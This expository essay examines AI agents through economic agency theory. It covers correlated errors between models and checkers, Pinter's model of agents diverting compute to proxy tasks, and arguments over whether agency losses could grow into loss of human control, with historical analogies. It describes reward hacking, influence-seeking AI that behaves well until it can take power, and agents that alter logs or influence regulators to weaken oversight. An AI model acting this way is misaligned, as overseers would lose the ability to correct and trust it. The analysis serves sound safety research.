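In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often different models make the same mistakes. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. If models picked wrong answers at random, these figures would be 13% and 33%.

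The percentages aren't estimates of *r*, because they cover only questions that both models got wrong and don't show how often that happens. Some wrong answers are also closer to the truth than others, so two models might choose the same one without sharing any particular flaw.

When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after accounting for those similarities. One model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. The study appeared in June 2025 and used multiple-choice questions, so it is only indirect evidence about today's agents. If agreement has kept rising with accuracy,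 newer models may share more of their mistakes.

Checks along a chain catch fewer errors when the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the worker. Suppose a checker also fails half of the tasks the worker gets wrong. It approves the work if their answers match, and a person corrects the work if they differ. If the checker makes the same mistake in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, it misses 30% of the worker's errors. With one such check per layer and *a* at 0.95 before repair, ten layers deliver 86%. If the checker made the same mistake in only a third of the cases where both are wrong, the chain would deliver 92%. If it repeated every mistake the worker made, the chain would deliver 60%, the same as with no checks.

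Kim and colleagues found this problem when they used one model's answers to mark another's. The marking model overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct. Its scores were particularly inflated for models from the same company or family. It underrated more accurate models because it marked them down on questions it had got wrong. A weak checker can therefore miss a worker's errors and flag its correct work as wrong.

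Using many different models protects less than their number suggests. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that used language models to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms ranking at random, about 0.3% of applicants should get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so their exclusion wasn't necessarily a mistake.

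In a related simulation, where each firm could hire one person, firms did worst at hiring the strongest applicants when they all used the same model. They did best with the latest model from each AI company, even though those models were more alike than a random selection. Accuracy can also matter more than variety when choosing a checker. Suppose one checker fails on 30% of the tasks the worker got wrong and repeats the worker's mistake in 80% of those cases. It misses 24% of the errors. A less similar checker that fails on 60% of the tasks and repeats the mistake in half of those cases misses 30%.

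## Whether market competition restrains diversion

A firm whose agents waste less can charge less than its rivals and take their customers. Economists have long debated whether competition restrains managers. Eugene Fama argued in *Agency Problems and the Theory of the Firm* (1980) that the job market disciplines managers, because one who wastes shareholders' money can expect lower pay later. In *The Market Mechanism as an Incentive Scheme* (1983), Oliver Hart gave product markets a similar role. A manager in Hart's model only has to reach a profit target, so he can work less hard when costs fall. But if costs fall across the whole industry, firms run by their owners expand and push down the price, so the manager can't ease off as much.

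Hart's argument only works if some firms don't have the agency problem, and Fama's only works if the agent cares about its future pay. David Scharfstein showed in 1988 that Hart's result can also reverse if managers value income above a fixed amount. Jensen and Meckling had already pointed out that competition can't drive out a firm whose rivals have agency costs at least as high as its own. That could easily happen with AI. If every firm in an industry rents the same model and loses 3% of the value of its work, none has an advantage, and customers probably bear much of the loss.

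In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, examines whether market prices might instead change what an AI agent wants to do, even if no firm goes out of business.

### How prices could reach an agent

Pinter's model contains many small, identical firms, each with a fixed amount of computing capacity *A*. An AI agent at each firm puts *a* units into useful work and diverts the other *b* units to a proxy task. At a software company, for example, the agent might spend computing time on passing its performance evaluations without delivering the software the company wanted. The owner knows what the agent values but can't control how it uses the capacity. After the agent divides the capacity, the owner hires workers to complete the useful work.

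Unlike the robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, this agent cares about more than the proxy. It chooses *b* to maximise

*mΠ(A − b) + ψ log(1 + b/b₀)*,

where

- *Π* is the firm's profit, which depends on the capacity left for useful work;
- *m* is the share of that profit people expect to keep, given the risk of a disaster that hits all firms at once;
- *ψ* is the weight the agent puts on the proxy score;
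- *b₀* sets how quickly further diversion stops adding to the score.

If the agent diverts anything, it stops at the point where

*mΠ′ = ψ/(b₀ + b)*.

The left side is the expected profit from one more unit of useful work (*Π′* is the extra profit before any disaster). The right side is what the same unit would add to the proxy score. If the left side is larger even at *b* = 0, the agent diverts nothing, so an agent can have misaligned aims without acting on them.

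If agents everywhere divert more, firms have less useful AI work for employees to build on, so they want fewer employees and wages fall. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to return to it, an effect Pinter calls price discipline.

Most of this restraint comes from diminishing returns inside the firm, which would exist without any competition, and the market provides the rest. With the values in Pinter's main example, if a single firm's agent halves its useful work, the next unit of that work is worth 59% more because the firm has less of it. If agents at every firm do the same, wages also fall by 13%, and the next unit is worth 74% more.

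### How a shared risk weakens the restraint

Pinter assumes that diversion also makes a common loss more likely. If total diversion is *X*, then with probability

*q = 1 − e^(−ξX)*

an event leaves people with only a fraction *ρ* of their income. The share of profit they expect to keep is *m* = 1 − (1 − *ρ*)*q*. The event doesn't affect the agent's proxy score, because the agent has already passed its evaluation. More diversion by others therefore makes useful work less rewarding compared with the proxy task, and each agent diverts more.

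The feedback gain measures the strength of this effect. It is the further diversion that one more unit of diversion causes through the higher risk, after wages have adjusted:

*gain = e / [(1 − γ)/a + 1/(b₀ + b)]*.

Here *e* is the proportional fall in *m* for each extra unit of diversion, and *γ* is the percentage rise in output from 1% more useful AI work. The first term in the brackets grows as useful work becomes scarce. The second depends on how quickly easy points on the proxy task run out. If the gain is below one, a change that would add one unit of diversion at a fixed level of risk ends up adding 1/(1 − gain) units.

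Several levels of diversion can be self-consistent, because agents who expect a high risk act in ways that produce it. In Pinter's main example, capacity is 1 and a common loss destroys 99% of output. The diversion and gain rows below are his figures, and the other two rows follow from his formulas.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion, as a share of capacity | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.87 |
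| Chance of a common loss | 14% | 83% | 99% |
| Output before any loss, compared with no diversion | 99% | 92% | 66% |
| Feedback gain | 0.58 | 1.37 | 0.38 |

The agents have the same aims and technology in every column, and differ only in what they expect. In the low case, the multiplier is about 2.4. The middle case is unstable. If agents expect slightly more diversion than 0.35, they divert more than they expected, and repeatedly revising their expectations takes them to 0.87. If they expect slightly less, they end up at 0.03. Pinter doesn't model whether a real economy would move this way, or how quickly.

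In this model, a gain above one doesn't make diversion grow forever, because as useful work becomes scarce, its value rises enough to bring the gain back below one. This limit depends partly on the assumption that firms can't produce anything without AI.

The example uses extreme numbers, since even the low case has a 14% chance of wiping out nearly all output. Pinter proves that there can be only one equilibrium if

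*ξ(1 − ρ)(A + b₀) / [4(1 − γ)] < 1*.

The left side is 1.70 in the example. It would be 0.86 if a common loss destroyed half of output instead of 99%, and only one level of diversion would then be self-consistent. The condition is sufficient for a single equilibrium but not necessary, so an economy that fails it may still have only one.

Where several equilibria are possible, a small change in the agents' aims can have a very large effect. With the other numbers in the example fixed, an equilibrium with no diversion exists as long as the proxy weight *ψ* is at or below 0.020. Raising *ψ* by 15%, to 0.023, increases diversion in the low equilibrium to 3% of capacity. Raising it another 18%, to about 0.0272, increases diversion to about 15%. At any higher weight, the low equilibrium disappears, and the only one left has about 90% of capacity diverted.

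Reversing the increase in the weight may not bring diversion back down, because agents may go on expecting high diversion until the weight falls below about 0.0167. A developer might get some warning from diversion's growing response to each small change in the weight, but only if it could measure diversion accurately.

A loss can also reduce diversion for a time. In a version of the model where households build up AI capacity by saving, a 20% loss of income leaves them with 20% less capacity the next year. Useful work becomes scarcer, so agents divert 7.5% of capacity instead of 10%, and the chance of another loss falls from 4.9% to 3.0%. Diversion and the risk of loss rise again as households rebuild their capacity.

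### Too much AI capacity or too little

Because firms share the risk, they may buy more AI capacity than is good for people as a whole. Each firm invests until the profit from another unit just covers its cost, without accounting for the effects of all firms expanding. When they all expand, wages rise and weaken price discipline, agents divert part of the new capacity, and a common loss becomes more likely. The higher risk encourages more diversion.

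In Pinter's one-sector example, firms install 1 unit of capacity when 0.86 would be best. At the level firms choose, another unit costs 0.200 in units of welfare and brings people a benefit of only 0.141. By his formulas, about three-quarters of that gap comes directly from the higher chance of a common loss, and only about 5% comes from the feedback on agents' incentives. The argument for restraint is therefore much like the argument for limiting pollution, and it doesn't depend on a feedback gain close to one.

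With two sectors, firms can install too little AI capacity. Suppose a final product combines software with devices, and the software agents divert 61% of their capacity while the device agents divert 0.25%. More AI capacity in the device sector produces more devices, so software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises, which makes useful work more attractive to the software agents. Each extra unit of device capacity reduces total diversion by about 0.02 units and raises welfare, while each extra unit of software capacity increases diversion by about 0.63 units and lowers welfare.

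A tax on AI capacity could therefore help or harm, depending on which sector is taxed. In this example, taxing software capacity raises welfare and taxing device capacity lowers it. Taxing both at 10% of the average marginal cost of installation raises welfare by the equivalent of only 0.047% of consumption. Pinter tested 27 combinations of proxy weights. A small expansion of the device sector raised welfare in 25 of them, though total diversion rose in 11 of those 25. The result disappears if buyers can easily replace one good with the other. The example shows that a general rule against AI investment could be wrong, but a government could not use it to identify which sectors to tax.

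More verification doesn't necessarily raise welfare either. Suppose owners can pay for hidden tests that reduce the agent's reward for the proxy task. If all owners buy more tests, diversion falls and useful production expands. Firms then compete for workers, and higher wages make useful work less profitable, which cancels part of the improvement. Each owner decides how much to spend as if wages would stay the same, so each expects a larger benefit than owners get when they all buy more tests. If diversion created no common risk, they would spend slightly too much on verification. With a common risk, verification also protects other firms, so owners could spend too much or too little.

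In Pinter's model, moving a little money from new capacity to verification raises welfare whenever diversion creates a common risk and the gain is below one. At first, the better-controlled agents do as much useful work with less capacity, and divert less. The lower risk then encourages more useful work.

### Twelve estimates from language models

Nobody has measured the quantities this model needs. Pinter asked four language models, labelled Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok, to assess an imaginary British economy with 10,000 software firms over one year. He collected three sets of answers from each and calculated what they implied.

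| | Range across the twelve central estimates |
|---|---|
| **Language models' answers** | |
| Diversion if there were no common risk | 1% to 6.5% of capacity |
| Chance of a common loss if agents diverted 10% | 0.5% to 2.5% |
| Income people keep after a common loss | 80% to 90% |
| **Calculated results** | |
| Diversion | 1.0% to 6.6% of capacity |
| Chance of a common loss | 0.1% to 1.3% |
| Feedback gain | 0.004 to 0.019 |

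These results are language models' opinions fed into a stylised model, and they aren't evidence about what AI agents do. The low diversion comes almost entirely from the answers, since the feedback adds at most 0.13 percentage points. The language models disagreed about what counted as diversion, with some describing agents that manipulated tests inside one firm and others describing actions that affected shared systems. The twelve answers came from four language models and are far from independent, especially as different models tend to make the same mistakes. The language models were also judging AI systems much like themselves.

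The exercise shows which beliefs would have to be wrong for the feedback to matter. All twelve central estimates imply a single equilibrium, and they still do when Pinter varies two assumptions he hadn't asked the language models about. But in two pessimistic scenarios, out of the 36 that the language models supplied, the calculated chance of a common loss was 68% and 83%. Pinter also combined values within one model's stated ranges and found three equilibria, with diversion of zero, 8.5% and 28%. No language model proposed that combination, so the result shows that multiple equilibria are possible but not how likely they are.

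### Agents that don't respond to prices

Price discipline can work only on an agent that cares about profit and knows how its work affects profit. Hadfield and Koh's doubts about what AI agents have learned to pursue are therefore a serious problem for the argument. A coding agent that stops when the tests pass probably doesn't know what engineers earn, and a fall in their wages wouldn't lead it to write better code.

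If diversion is a habit of this kind, neither side of Pinter's model has much effect. Lower wages don't draw the agent back to useful work, and a higher risk of a common loss doesn't drive it away. The feedback gain is zero, and diversion stays where training left it until someone changes the training or replaces the model. Experiments point to trained habits more often than to calculation, so this may be the better description of many agents today. Prices could still influence an owner who knows about the diversion, since the owner has more reason to pay for checks or a better model when useful work is worth more.

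The model also assumes that diverted work brings in no revenue. Catalini and colleagues describe "counterfeit utility", output that satisfies measurable proxies but not what people wanted. If customers pay full price for software because it passes its tests, diversion costs the firm nothing until the faults appear. Until then, a firm that sells such software can undercut one that doesn't, so competition makes the problem worse.

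The feedback also depends on the assumption that a common loss hurts profits more than it hurts the agent's score. Pinter shows that if both fall in the same proportion, the feedback disappears, although diversion still puts other firms at risk. The assumption is plausible for an agent that earns its score as soon as it submits its work, but less plausible if the disaster also shuts down the computers the agent runs on.

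Not every kind of diversion threatens other firms. Pinter points to the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to firms' reliance on shared software. After a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, researchers found network disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they studied. This ordinary software error shows how far a failure can spread, but not how often diversion would cause one. An agent that breaks into a shared system might cause such a failure, while an agent that skips an annex almost certainly won't. Counting all diverted computing together can therefore mislead. In one version of the two-sector example, total diversion fell slightly while the chance of a common loss rose, because the added diversion was more harmful than the diversion it replaced.

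Each agent in the main model is too small to affect wages or risk. A provider that coordinated agents at many firms would take into account that diversion lowers its clients' wage bills, which encourages diversion, and that it endangers all of those clients at once, which discourages it. Putting more firms under one controller can therefore increase or reduce diversion, depending on which effect is larger.

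### Which agents spread

Pinter keeps the agents' aims fixed, but competition can also change which agents exist. Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes, in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), model AI as software that spreads itself. According to Chassang's *Interactive Alignment* (2026), they emphasise that self-promoting AI systems are hard to police when prices may not reflect what those systems really contribute. In their model, production eventually collapses even though people remain in charge.

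In Chassang's own model, AI agents run an economy that brews beer. Some agents grow barley and others grow hops, so they have to trade. Each agent then decides how much of its beer to give to people and how much to invest in taking over more farms. An agent that gives away half has half as much to invest as one that keeps everything. If all farms changed hands every round in proportion to investment, selfish agents would grow from 1% of the population to a majority in seven rounds.

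Generosity can last longer if agents refuse to trade with selfish ones. Chassang tested this in simulations where a language model made each agent's decisions by following a short written constitution, which the agent could revise between rounds:

- Agents that simply shared with people soon gave way to selfish ones.
- Agents that traded only with those who shared lasted longer, but eventually disappeared too.
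- Agents that also required their partners to enforce the same rule lasted longer still. Once selfish agents had gained a foothold, however, the strict agents had few partners left and collapsed faster.
- Agents that shared and enforced the rule only while they were a large enough majority kept sharing at a higher level and for longer than the others.

The last policy is less reassuring for people than for the agents, because its followers stop sharing while they are losing. All the policies that involve refusing trade also depend on agents seeing one another's constitutions, so an agent that could hide its selfishness would avoid being refused.

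It is unclear how much of this applies to present AI agents, because firms and developers choose them and they don't normally copy themselves using resources they have kept. Selection may also be slow. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) finds that it can take many human generations when the fastest-growing type starts out rare or has only a small advantage, so good behaviour early on may not last. For now, selection by customers is more relevant. If customers choose agents by test scores, agents that do well on tests will spread, even if they neglect other things.

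Competition for customers can also favour good agents, even if no provider shares the customer's aims exactly. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, study a user who assesses several AI providers and picks the one that serves her best. How well she does depends on how closely some weighted average of the providers' aims matches her own. Suppose she values speed and accuracy equally, while one provider cares mostly about speed and the other mostly about accuracy. An equal mixture of their aims would match hers, and competition for her business pushes both providers towards serving her well. In the cases they computed, the user always did at least as well as the theory predicted, and sometimes much better.

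Competition helps when providers' faults differ. If every provider's agent gives no weight to reading annexes, no mixture of their aims includes it, so adding more such providers doesn't help. The user also has to judge correctly how well each provider would serve her. A firm that compares suppliers by their completed contracts and tidy summaries has no reason to choose the one whose agents read the annexes, especially if that supplier charges more.

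## When agency losses could turn into loss of control

Most of the losses described so far end with the task. When an agent skips an annex, the firm loses $150 and the agent keeps nothing. People lose control only if agents gain money, access or influence from one loss that makes the next loss easier to cause or harder to reverse. Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether ordinary agency problems could build up this way.

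### A slow failure and a sudden one

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a slow failure, possibly followed by a sudden one. The slow failure starts with proxies. A campaign can learn by trial and error which message makes Bob vote for Alice, but not whether electing her would help create the society he wants. Machine learning makes it much easier to reach goals that people can measure quickly, so those goals increasingly determine what happens. Companies raise profits by manipulating customers, and police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them.

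At first, people notice these problems and correct the proxies. Christiano expects this work to become too complicated for them eventually, so they hand it to systems that also pursue something easy to measure. There may never be a time when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because people do get richer for a while. A country that slowed down would also fall behind its rivals.

In the sudden failure Christiano describes, some AI systems seek influence for its own sake. Training favours whatever scores well, and a system that wants influence has a good reason to score well. Christiano doesn't claim to know how common such systems would be. One reason to worry is that many different goals would lead a system to seek influence. But developers train a system through many small changes, so it may acquire roughly the right aims before it can work out that scoring well would help it gain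 influence.

AI systems that seek influence would behave well as long as that was the best way to gain it. Eventually, people might depend on them so heavily that society couldn't recover if many failed at once, which can happen when they are copies of one model. A war or cyberattack could then set off a chain of failures, and some systems would have more to gain from the aftermath than from continuing to behave well.

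In an interview with AXRP (2021), an AI safety podcast, Christiano explained why people couldn't simply take back their work after handing it to something like 100 billion AI workers. They would have nobody else to do it, and the AI workers could stop them.

In response to the original post, Richard Ngo objected that the systems with the most influence would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police one another. Wei Dai replied that many Chinese military commanders had turned into warlords at about the same time without close coordination. Carl Shulman, another reader, doubted that the slow failure would last long. He expected that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to repair the damage, and that people who had lost the power to do so would lose nearly everything else. Christiano's median expectation was that people would solve the problem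 well enough to avoid catastrophe.

### Whether smarter agents cost more

Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, replied that economists' large literature on agency problems doesn't support this fear. He finds it plausible that agency losses and rents grow roughly in proportion to the work agents do. At the 3% loss rate in the earlier example, principals who delegate $2 trillion of work instead of $1 trillion lose $60 billion instead of $30 billion, but their benefits also double. Losses would have to grow much faster than benefits to make people worse off.

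Economists have found many things that make delegation harder, such as hidden actions, noisy results, agents who are hard to replace and agents who can easily coordinate. According to Hanson, greater intelligence isn't one of them. Standard models assume that agents reason perfectly, yet the agents in them usually earn only modest rents. Hanson asks readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and suspects the child would do better with smarter ones.

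Christiano answered that these models also assume a perfectly rational principal. He argued that a principal whose agent is much smarter is in the same position as one who lacks information the agent has. Hanson replied that only certain kinds of information cause agency problems, particularly information about an agent's ability and effort. He added that some models combine a less rational principal with a perfectly rational agent, and that they don't produce huge additional rents.

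Christiano also changed the example of the child monarch. Suppose the king next door gets much smarter advisers. To keep up, the child has to defer to her own advisers more and more, until she no longer understands what they are doing. Hanson wanted to see a model in which smarter agents make both competitors worse off. One is easy to construct:

| | The other kingdom keeps control | The other kingdom defers to advisers |
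|---|---|---|
| **This kingdom keeps control** | 10 | 4 |
| **This kingdom defers to advisers** | 12 | 7 |

These invented numbers show how well this kingdom's ruler does. Each ruler does better by deferring, whatever the other does, so both defer and end up with 7 instead of 10. Smarter advisers could hurt both rulers in this way, but the result depends entirely on the numbers. If mutual deference gave each ruler 15 because the advisers made both kingdoms rich, neither would be worse off.

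Hanson's argument shows that greater intelligence alone doesn't imply ruinous agency costs, so anyone who predicts them needs to explain how they would arise. But the argument doesn't show that losses will stay proportional. Several items on his list may apply strongly to AI agents, which do much of their work unseen and may coordinate easily. Others favour the principal, since a firm can replace an AI agent more easily than an experienced manager. Hanson also thought it was too early to work on the problem because nobody yet knew the details of powerful AI. That was more reasonable in 2019, before researchers could run experiments on working agents.

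### The courts in the background

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, took up the example of the child monarch. Richard III deposed the young Edward V of England, whom he was supposed to protect. The Empress Dowager Cixi put the Guangxu Emperor of China under house arrest. The chief administrator of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, deposed the ten-year-old king Athitayawong after 36 days. Armstrong argued that economists find modest losses because they study agents whom courts, rivals and police can punish. Institutions might not be able to restrain powerful AI agents in the same way.

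Advisers have also overthrown many adult rulers. One commenter noted that the relevant comparison is whether children lose their thrones more often than adults. If they don't, the gap in wisdom between ruler and adviser may matter little. Armstrong gave examples but no rates, so he can't settle that question. Hanson similarly objected that a few betrayals don't show that smarter agents cause bigger problems. He added that political scientists and sociologists also use agency theory, though he accepted that its models usually leave out norms and laws.

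Armstrong's examples show that a limit on losses can come from outside the relationship between principal and agent. An estate agent might undersell a house, but the law stops him from taking it. We can learn little from relationships like that about what happens when the law doesn't work. But the examples don't show that institutions would fail to restrain AI agents, and software permissions can enforce some rules without a court.

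### What the existing models leave out

In 2020, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the agency literature and consulted several economists to find out what it implied about AI. They also asked Christiano whether his account required enormous agency rents. He said the rents could be ordinary, and the main harm would come later, when AI agents used what they had accumulated to influence the future or fight people for control of it.

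Agency models don't cover the later stage, when agents use the rents they have collected. Carlier and Davidson compare it to an agent who buys a gun with her pay and shoots her principal. The shooting is a disaster for the principal, but only the pay counts as rent. The two sides were therefore arguing partly about different things, since Hanson was talking about the size of rents and Christiano about their eventual use.

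Carlier and Davidson also found that economists' results transfer poorly to AI, for several reasons:

- Despite extensive searching, they found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent.
- Small changes in a model's assumptions can reverse its conclusions, so a result about salespeople may not hold for AI agents.
- Most models assume that courts enforce contracts perfectly.
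- Most models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take.

The last assumption rules out unpleasant surprises. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined an AI that was asked to reverse ocean acidification and found a chemical reaction that worked but used up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. A principal who knew about that action would forbid it. Economists can model principals who are unaware of some actions, but those Carlier and Davidson consulted thought they learned little from such models, because the conclusions follow almost immediately from the assumptions.

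Hanson responded that people could make the same complaint about any theory's assumptions, and that supply and demand is a useful model even though its conclusions follow quite directly from its assumptions. He also said he had only placed the burden of argument on those who think AI is radically different, and had not claimed that existing research strongly contradicts Christiano.

Carlier and Davidson were less dismissive of agency theory than their list might suggest, and thought new models could help estimate how much AI agents would gain. This matters because rents could make the agents rich. But a principal with all the bargaining power may be able to leave the agent with no rents, as Wei Dai pointed out to them.

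### From rent to power

A small model can show what the dispute turns on. It is an illustration, with invented numbers, and not a forecast. Suppose AI agents hold a share *x* of society's resources, including money, computing capacity and control over important systems. Each year they capture *a* + *bx*, and people recover *cx*. The change in their share is

*a + bx − cx*,

where

- *a* is what agents would capture even if they held nothing;
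- *b* is how much more they capture for each unit they already hold;
- *c* is the fraction of their holdings that people take back each year.

If *b* is below *c*, the share settles where the change is zero, at

*x = a/(c − b)*.

With *a* at 1% and *c* at 20%, the share would settle at 5% if holding resources didn't help agents capture more. The table shows what happens at higher values of *b*, starting from zero.

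| *b* | Agents' share after 10 years | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.5% | Settles at 10% |
| 18% | 9.1% | Settles at 50% |
| 20% | 10.0% | Keeps rising by one percentage point a year |
| 22% | 10.9% | Passes 50% after 35 years and speeds up |

After ten years, a society in which the agents' share will level off at 50% looks much like one in which it will never stop growing. The share at that point is therefore a poor predictor of whether people will keep control. People would learn more by estimating *b* and *c* directly, for instance by measuring whether agents with more resources evade audits more often and how long people take to recover what agents have taken.

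The feedback gain in this model is *b/c*. When people recover 20% a year, agents keep each unit for an average of five years. If *b* is 10% a year, agents use each unit to capture another half a unit over those five years, so the gain is 0.5. When *b* is 18%, the gain is 0.9, and when *b* is 20%, the gain is 1. This feedback gain differs from the one in Pinter's market model, where diversion spreads through the risk of a common loss, even if agents keep nothing.

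The basic model also assumes that people are equally good at recovering resources however few they have left. Suppose instead that their recovery rate falls as the agents' share grows, so that *c* is 20% × (1 − *x*). With *b* at 10%, the share now settles at about 14% instead of 10%. But if a crisis pushes it above 36%, it keeps rising and people can't reverse it. With *b* above about 11%, the share never settles. A larger share could instead alarm people into checking harder, which would raise *c* and keep the share smaller.

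Agents could gain more from their resources by using them to weaken oversight, for example by altering logs or influencing the people who set the rules. Dependence on agents would have a similar effect, because a firm that can't operate without them will grant them access it would otherwise refuse. Agents may also capture more by pooling resources. A thousand agents with $10 each can do little alone, but together they have $10,000 to spend on something that helps all of them.

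People can recover more of their losses when they can replace an agent quickly, preferably with a model that doesn't share its faults. Independent checks help people find what agents have taken, and enforceable rules let them take it back even if the agents or their suppliers object. Each of these safeguards can weaken as people rely more on AI. Every available model might have the same fault, so that replacing one helps little, or the only systems able to enforce a rule might be the ones it is supposed to restrain.

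Hanson, Christiano and Armstrong disagree mainly about these quantities. Hanson doubts that *b* rises with intelligence, Christiano expects it to rise as people lose the ability to understand the system, and Armstrong warns that *c* may depend on institutions that AI could overpower.

For most current agents, *x* is probably close to zero, because they gain nothing lasting from ordinary lapses. The model applies only if agents can keep something from one task to the next, have aims that lead them to use it, and go uncorrected long enough to do so. A large agency cost therefore doesn't by itself imply a large risk of losing control.

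### Company servants with their own businesses

The trading companies of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries show what chronic slack led to when principals could hardly monitor their agents. Letters between London or Amsterdam and Asia took many months, and employees in Asia used company resources to trade for themselves.

Servants of the English East India Company traded openly on their own account for much of its history. *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company* (Hejeebu 2005) argues that this private trade was part of what made their contracts work. Like the wage premium in Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, it gave servants something to lose if the company dismissed them. Salaries and the bonds servants posted before they were hired did little to enforce the contracts. In the accumulation model, private trade corresponds to a large *a* with a high *c*, because servants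 took a great deal but the company could still get rid of them.

That balance became harder to keep after 1757, when the company's servants gained control of territory, taxes and an army in Bengal. A servant who controlled soldiers could extract far more than one who traded cloth. The people of Bengal suffered much of the harm, though they had never hired the company and had no say in its contracts. By 1773 the company needed a loan from the British government, and Parliament began to regulate it. The directors in London could no longer restrain their servants on their own, but Parliament was powerful enough to intervene. It isn't clear who could intervene if governments themselves depended on AI agents.

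The Dutch East India Company tried harder to keep Asian trade for itself. *In the shadow of the company* (Nierstrasz, 2008) examines its relations with its servants from 1740 to 1796. The company tolerated some private fortunes because the prospect of wealth attracted recruits to dangerous postings. This arrangement worked for both sides until the company's finances deteriorated. The Dutch state took over in 1796, and the company ceased to exist a few years later.

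Historians disagree about how much the servants' private trade contributed. The company also suffered badly in a war with Britain from 1780 to 1784. In a 1996 article, the sociologist Julia Adams emphasised that the English presence in Asia gave Dutch servants another way to trade and send their profits home, which made them less dependent on their employer. Her earlier article, *Trading States, Trading Places* (1994), shows that the principals were divided too. The Dutch state had created separate companies for the East and West Indies, and their conflicting policies set off a struggle that weakened Dutch colonialism in the Atlantic.

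This suggests that, for AI, outside opportunities can matter as much as hidden action. A Dutch servant in 1650 had few alternatives to the company's network, but his successor a century later had English partners. An AI agent that can reach only its employer's computers is in the position of the servant in 1650, while one that can rent computing elsewhere is closer to that of his successor.

The Royal African Company, founded in 1672, failed in another way. The English crown granted it a monopoly on England's trade with West Africa, above all the trade in enslaved people. Norton (2015), in *Principal Agent Relations and the Decline of the Royal African Company*, reports that the company raised £111,100 in capital but owed about £150,000 by 1692. It made its agents post bonds to stop them from helping interlopers, English traders who ignored the monopoly. The interlopers kept trading, and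 Parliament opened the trade to them in 1698.

Some economic historians blame the company's failure almost entirely on its inability to keep out competitors. Norton argues that poor control of its staff, expensive forts and unpaid debts from planters also contributed. He adds that the company couldn't respond freely because it was itself an agent of the crown. It maintained forts that served England's imperial ambitions but may never have paid for themselves. The English East India Company, by contrast, reduced the threat from interlopers by bringing private trade into its official channels.

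None of these companies' servants took over the country that had chartered their company. Shareholders could lose control of a company, but the state could still regulate or replace it. The cases give some support to Hanson's view that chronic agency losses usually remain limited, but only where a stronger institution backs the principal. In Bengal, where no local institution was strong enough to stop them, the English East India Company's servants did take control.

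### Armies and the price of loyalty

An army is an agent that may be stronger than its principal. Daron Acemoglu, Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni published a model in 2010 of a ruling elite that needs soldiers to stay in power. An army strong enough to suppress the elite's opponents may also be strong enough to overthrow the elite, so the elite has to pay it to stay loyal.

In a simpler example with invented numbers, suppose an army could seize $10 billion a year through a coup that has a 30% chance of success, and would get nothing if it failed. If the army doesn't mind risk, the government has to pay it at least $3 billion a year to prevent the coup. If the chance of success rises to 60%, the minimum payment rises to $6 billion. This payment is a rent, but it depends more on the army's ability to take power than on how hard it is to watch what soldiers do.

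Paying the army can prevent a coup now but make a later one easier. If the army spends part of its $3 billion on weapons that increase its chance of success, the government has to pay more the following year. This is the same feedback as *b* in the accumulation model. A government can break it by paying soldiers in ways that don't strengthen the army as a whole, such as pensions they would lose after a failed coup.

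In the model, planned reforms can also provoke the loss of control they were meant to prevent. A new democratic government may want to pay the army generously now and reduce its power later. If the army expects its income to fall to $1 billion a year after the reforms, a coup worth $3 billion a year on average looks better than waiting. The government might sincerely promise not to make the cuts, but the army has little reason to believe it.

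The comparison with AI is weaker here, because an AI agent has no wage to lose and, by default, no reason to want power. If some AI agents did want to keep what they had, people would be safer restricting them before they became hard to replace, so that firms and governments would not need to reward them for staying loyal.

### How people could lose influence to obedient agents

Armies also show that perfect obedience can be dangerous. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, so a ruler who harms too many people risks losing the army's support. This form of agency slack is a loss for the ruler, but it protects everyone else. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that automating police and armies would weaken this protection even if every machine did exactly as the government ordered.

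They make the same argument about much of society. People influence governments and markets deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because governments and markets need them to function. A state that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them and keep them fairly content. States funded by oil often depend less on their citizens and listen to them less. If AI systems did most of the work and produced most of the tax revenue, many more states might be in that position.

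Workers receive about 60% of American national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. Firms mostly make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because they work. If AI replaced their labour, the economy could keep growing while producing less and less of what they wanted. Kulveit and colleagues also point to simulations in which wages rise in the early stages of automation and collapse before it is complete. If those simulations are right, rising wages wouldn't be much reassurance about what came next.

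This could happen without any agent scheming or even shirking. Each firm replaces workers because its rivals do, and each agent carries out its instructions, so the firm's agency costs could be zero. In the accumulation model, *x* could grow through ordinary business decisions as people hand over control. An agency model that compares an agent's work with its principal's wishes would miss the problem, because the harm comes from the combined effect of many principals getting what they asked for.

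One objection is that the different parts of society would restrain each other. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would make people depend on the state's goodwill just as the state stopped depending on their taxes, and that companies could use their new wealth to influence the government. They are right that one institution doesn't automatically correct another, but their examples don't show that institutions usually fail to do so. The tobacco industry influenced politicians and public opinion for decades, yet many governments eventually taxed and restricted smoking.

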